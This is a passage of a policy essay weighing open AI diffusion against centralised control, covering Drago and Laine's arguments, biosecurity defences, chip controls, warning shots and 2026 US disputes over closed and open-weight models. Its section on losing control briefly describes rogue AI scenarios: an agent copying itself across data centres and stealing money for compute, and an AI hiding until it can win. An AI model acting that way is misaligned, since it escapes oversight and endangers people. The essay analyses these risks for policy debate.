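Drago answered Docker's question about the next danger by comparing AI to pandemics, which governments cannot ban but can prepare for. The comparison works well for some of his proposals, such as ultraviolet lamps, which can kill a virus that nobody has seen before. It works less well for training filters, which remove only the subjects that their designers thought of. The designers cannot filter out another subject once people have downloaded the model.

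Some opponents of spreading AI in general take this worry further, arguing that very advanced AI might design many kinds of cheap weapon and that hardening would have to work against all of them. A defence against mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, would do nothing against insect-sized drones. These opponents still think each defence is worth having, because it makes it safe to release AI that can design only the weapons that defence covers. But they think the most powerful AI would have to stay restricted at least until defenders had installed protections everywhere, and perhaps permanently, so they prefer a few AIs under wide political control.

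Governments could instead try to control the materials that weapons require. The same opponents answer that this might take as much power as restricting AI, because the authorities would have to watch every DNA order and every laboratory, including hidden ones. The new American policy is far less intrusive than that, but closing its gaps would make it more so. To catch an order split among several suppliers, for example, the suppliers would have to share information about what their customers buy.

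One reply is that resilience could work if AI capabilities were fairly evenly spread, because groups of defenders could then protect themselves with AI about as good as the attackers'. It would not work if some people had far better AI than others. This reply suits Drago and Laine, who want power over AI to be widely shared. But it fails for attacks that cost much less than the defences against them, as an attack with an engineered pathogen might.

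### How much time the defences have

The METR trend that gave Drago and Laine hope of a few more years is a poor guide to misuse, because AI can help an attacker long before it can finish a month of work by itself. Just five months after their series appeared, Anthropic detected the attackers who were using Claude Code, and cybersecurity defences were not yet ready.

The timing in biology could be just as tight. The American screening rules will not apply in full until October 2027. Suppose a closed model gained a dangerous new biological ability on the day the policy came out. If open models are about six months behind, as Zvi estimated for Kimi K3, an open model would have the same ability by May 2027, about five months before the rules apply in full.

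Kapoor and Narayanan likewise think that restricting access to AI can gain at most a few months, and they want governments to use that time to strengthen defences. A few months may be enough to fix a flaw in a web browser and send the update to most users. Fitting ultraviolet lamps in hospitals or rewriting the software that runs a power grid would take much longer.

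## Is central control the greater danger?

Drago and Laine's second reply, which would still matter if the defences came late, is that central control of AI is more dangerous than letting it spread. They argue that anyone with sole control of AI that can do all work also controls the economy. *The Intelligence Curse* compares this to central planning in a footnote.

### One holder or many

Drago and Laine criticize three proposals for preventing AI disasters. One comes from PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a global body to decide when anyone could train a model with more than a billion parameters, fewer than OpenAI's old GPT-2 had. The body would also decide when companies could release general-purpose models, even if individual countries objected. PauseAI concedes that "centralization of AI might make takeover risks worse".

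The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" for a world where ordinary people could cause mass catastrophes. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck, AI would classify what they were doing, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants to lock down the AI labs and launch a national effort called "The Project".

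Drago and Laine expect that an authority with such powers would keep them. Marxist-Leninists promised that the dictatorship of the proletariat would wither away, but it gave Stalin the means to build a stronger and more brutal state.

This argument works better against Aschenbrenner than against PauseAI. The Project would own the AI and could live off it, as an oil state lives off oil. PauseAI's regulator, which would own no AI, might abuse its power to grant permission, but governments would still need people's labour and taxes as long as it kept AI from replacing workers.

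Drago has since conceded much of this. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that the curse does not arise if nobody builds AI that can replace people, though he did not endorse that policy and was unsure it could work. He was mainly criticizing plans to let one closely watched developer build such AI because a dozen developers would be too many. If that developer succeeded, he said, whoever controlled the result would be "a de facto dictator unless they choose not to be". He thinks the likely choice is between one holder of such AI and many, and he prefers many.

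But several companies could hold the model weights, rather than just one. Millions of people could then run businesses with AI from ten competing companies without having the weights themselves. They could face price rises and might lose access, but no single person would rule them. Drago's argument is therefore strong against a national monopoly but weaker against a rule that keeps only the most dangerous models closed.

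### Losing control of an AI

People who favour a single project often say that it would be less likely to lose control of its AI because, with no rival to outrun, it could proceed carefully. Drago and Laine answer that widespread AI makes a takeover harder, unless AI improves itself extremely fast. They accept that if it did, the priority would be never to create a rogue AI.

Spreading AI also means that more people could lose control of an AI agent or deliberately release a dangerous one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. ChaosGPT, an early agent whose user told it to cause harm, achieved nothing. A much more capable agent might copy itself across data centres and steal money to pay for its computing.

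If each developer had a 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one of ten independent developers would do so is about 18%. Spreading AI would then reduce the danger only if it cut a rogue AI's chance of taking over to less than about a ninth of what it would be with a single developer. It could do that, and a single project racing a foreign rival might also be careless, but Drago and Laine do not estimate either effect.

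Some kinds of diffusion do not create new developers. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people can use today's open models but cannot improve them as a leading lab could. Distributed training, which Drago and Laine also support, might change that. But removing a model's safeguards and letting it run unsupervised does not require training a new one.

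The assumption about speed is also harder to meet than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a human. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A developer with a six-month lead could make five years of progress before its rivals reached the point where the acceleration began. The rivals' AI might be little use against any AI that escaped from the leader.

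Even with slower progress, defenders with equally good AI might not be able to stop an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a rogue AI that uses hacked robots to spread pathogens. Defenders would still have to make and distribute vaccines. The reply about rogue AI therefore depends on the offence-defence balance, as the reply about misuse does.

### Nonproliferation without a monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a single national project, but because they think China could see it by satellite, would fear its success and would probably sabotage it. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain rival powers much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the most dangerous AI from them.

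They would let a technology spread widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but does only local harm, they think restricting it is debatable. They think AI gives attackers the advantage in biology, where cures take longer to develop than pathogens, and against rarely patched critical infrastructure.

Their restrictions would start with the chips. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be. A chip could estimate its location by measuring signal delays and disable itself if someone moved it to a forbidden country. Developers would guard the weights of their strongest models against theft, and AI companies would detect and refuse malicious requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

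This plan could still let ordinary people use hosted AI and several developers compete, but it would rule out open weights for the most dangerous models. It might also conflict with Drago and Laine's hope for a graphics processor in every home, if home processors became powerful enough to need a licence. Falling costs would make the chip controls less effective over time.

Chip controls could also help limit totalitarian states' access to AI, a restriction Drago and Laine already accept. But open weights work against this restriction, because a dictator's secret police can download them as easily as a small business can. Drago and Laine do not explain how they would resolve this conflict.

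### A few systems under wide political control

Some people oppose spreading AI in general and fear many kinds of cheap weapons. They also think restrictions will fail unless the enforcer has the strongest AI. As training became cheaper, the enforcer would have to watch more and more people, or use an early lead to shut down unauthorized projects. Either way, it could not impose its rules on groups with equally strong AI.

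These opponents doubt that deterrence could replace enforcement. Deterrence has worked among a few nuclear powers, but if there were thousands of holders, some would want to use their weapons.

They conclude that some concentration of power is unavoidable, and that the task is to give more people political control over a few systems. A legislature could vote on an AI's priorities, or the AI could consult digital representatives of all the voters. Legislators would need to see inside the project from the beginning, so that its leaders could not secretly make the AI loyal to themselves. If this failed, these opponents still expect AI to make welfare so cheap that a lone ruler with a little goodwill could give everyone a very good life.

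Drago and Laine worry that rulers would no longer need to look after people, however little it cost, so the point about cheap welfare does not answer them. A ruler with some goodwill might look after people anyway, but they would have no remedy if the next ruler didn't.

Political control is a better answer, and Drago and Laine already want some of it, including digital advocates that would help politicians learn what voters want. But they think institutions would not last long on their own once people had lost their economic power. A vote limits the people who run the AI only if they cannot ignore the result. Drago told The Cognitive Revolution that full automation would put more pressure on institutions than oil put on Norway's, and he does not think America's are in good enough condition to withstand it.

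Drago and Laine's own plan has a similar weakness. Courts and police would still have to protect people's ownership of the AI agents that provided their income, and the state could seize those agents instead. People with powerful AI on their own hardware could resist seizure better than people with only a vote or an account with an AI company. But AI strong enough to hold off a hostile government could also do enormous harm if its owner misused it.

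### A disaster that ends diffusion

Critics worried about misuse can also use Drago and Laine's reasoning against their plan. If people use widely available AI to cause a disaster, the public may demand the central control that diffusion was supposed to prevent. Drago and Laine distinguish five kinds of warning shot and expect two of them to have this result.

| Warning shot | Response they expect |
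|---|---|
| An apparent malfunction with little harm | No change in policy |
| Small-scale misuse by a person | Minimal change, mostly to liability and criminal penalties |
| A large disaster caused by a rival country's AI, or by a group there using AI | A dramatic push to speed up AI at home |
| A large attack by a person using AI | Dramatic centralization, if AI's role is clear |
| A catastrophe that a rogue AI causes or attempts | Dramatic centralization |

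*The Intelligence Curse* cites Higgs's book *Crisis and Leviathan* for the claim that governments tend to keep the powers they gain in emergencies. A large attack made possible only by the spread of AI would therefore set back the paper's plan to diffuse AI a long way, perhaps permanently.

Drago and Laine see this danger, which is one reason they want defences first. But their support for open models does not strictly depend on those defences, so they need diffusion to prevent more centralization than it provokes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that power ends up concentrated if a few companies keep AI to themselves, and a 20% chance if AI spreads without a disaster. Diffusion would reduce the overall chance as long as the risk of a disaster leading to a crackdown that concentrates power stayed below 37.5%. By this measure, diffusion could be worthwhile despite a considerable risk of backlash,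 but the measure does not count the people the disaster would kill.

In his interview with Docker, Drago described warning shots differently, saying that in "a whole lot of scenarios" they would speed AI up because a frightened government would want better defences faster. He cited the footnote containing the five types, but the footnote gives this outcome for only one of them. He was arguing against people who hope that a disaster will make the world stop building AI, and he may be right that they are too hopeful. A government could also centralize AI while speeding it up. That would be especially bad for Drago and Laine's plan, since it would halt diffusion and leave less time to build defences.

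### Waiting for the first small disaster

In his August 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander shares some of Drago and Laine's hopes for open weights, which he thinks could help people enter the age of AGI as "free yeomen" rather than "corporate serfs". He doubts that open models will remain sustainable, but he would not spend political effort on banning them now. He expects criminals to use an open model for a costly wave of hacking, after which the public will panic and the government will ban open models.

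Alexander applies similar reasoning to bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists fail, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an anthrax letter campaign killing two people will be enough to prompt a ban. The models already in circulation would then be only slightly dangerous, so it would matter less that nobody could recall them.

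Alexander acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. If attempts come about once every two years and AI takes one year to go from doubling their effect to multiplying it a thousandfold, the chance of no attempt during that year is about 61%. He answers that better AI will also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking will probably get people's attention first. The second point is more convincing, because criminals attack computers all the time.

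His plan relies on governments reacting strongly to a small disaster, while Drago and Laine expect small-scale misuse to change very little. They also point out that nobody may know for years whether AI helped someone engineer a pandemic. A privately run open model would make this worse, because no company would have a record of the conversations.

Alexander does not recommend waiting for a warning from an AI that wants to take over, because such an AI would try to stay hidden until it was ready to win.

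### The American dispute of 2026

The American government began to intervene without waiting for a disaster. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI-enabled defences, including the strongest models where appropriate.

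Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* links the action to a dispute over a possible way around the models' safeguards that adversaries might have exploited. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

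The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But it warns that under secret rules a president could give one party early access to the best AI before an election and deny it to the other. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. This shows how quickly worries about misuse can give a government more control over AI, though it doesn't prove that the intelligence curse has begun.

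A separate dispute over open weights began after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese labs accused of copying American ones. On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI signed later, and the letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

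The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including developers losing control of their models. It argues that defenders need models as good as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves control of critical technology too concentrated. Drago and Laine make a similar case, but many signatories of the letter sell chips, cloud computing or services that benefit from free models.

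Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". But he rejected the letter's assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that AI could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on selling chips to China.

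Anthropic sells closed models, so it too has a commercial interest. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, was among those who warned that extra scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect large companies from competitors. Testing every capable model by the same standard would reduce that danger, but Amodei does not say in his statement what should happen to an open model that fails.

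MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says that the government should ban a dangerous open-weight model. He thinks the administration's framework is mistaken to exclude open models, as it apparently does. A ban could require sites such as Hugging Face to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop running them. Determined criminals might still find a copy, but the largest models need expensive hardware, so cutting off access to rented computers would stop some of these criminals. Reaching providers abroad would require cooperation with other countries, above all China.

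Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the United States had not put Chinese open-weight companies on its trade blacklist. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that companies were still lobbying through the Business Software Alliance. The toughest American action of the year was against closed models, whose developer could cut off public access when the government intervened. That supports Drago and Laine's fear that a state can easily control AI held by a few companies, but it also means that the models that are hardest to monitor are the least supervised.
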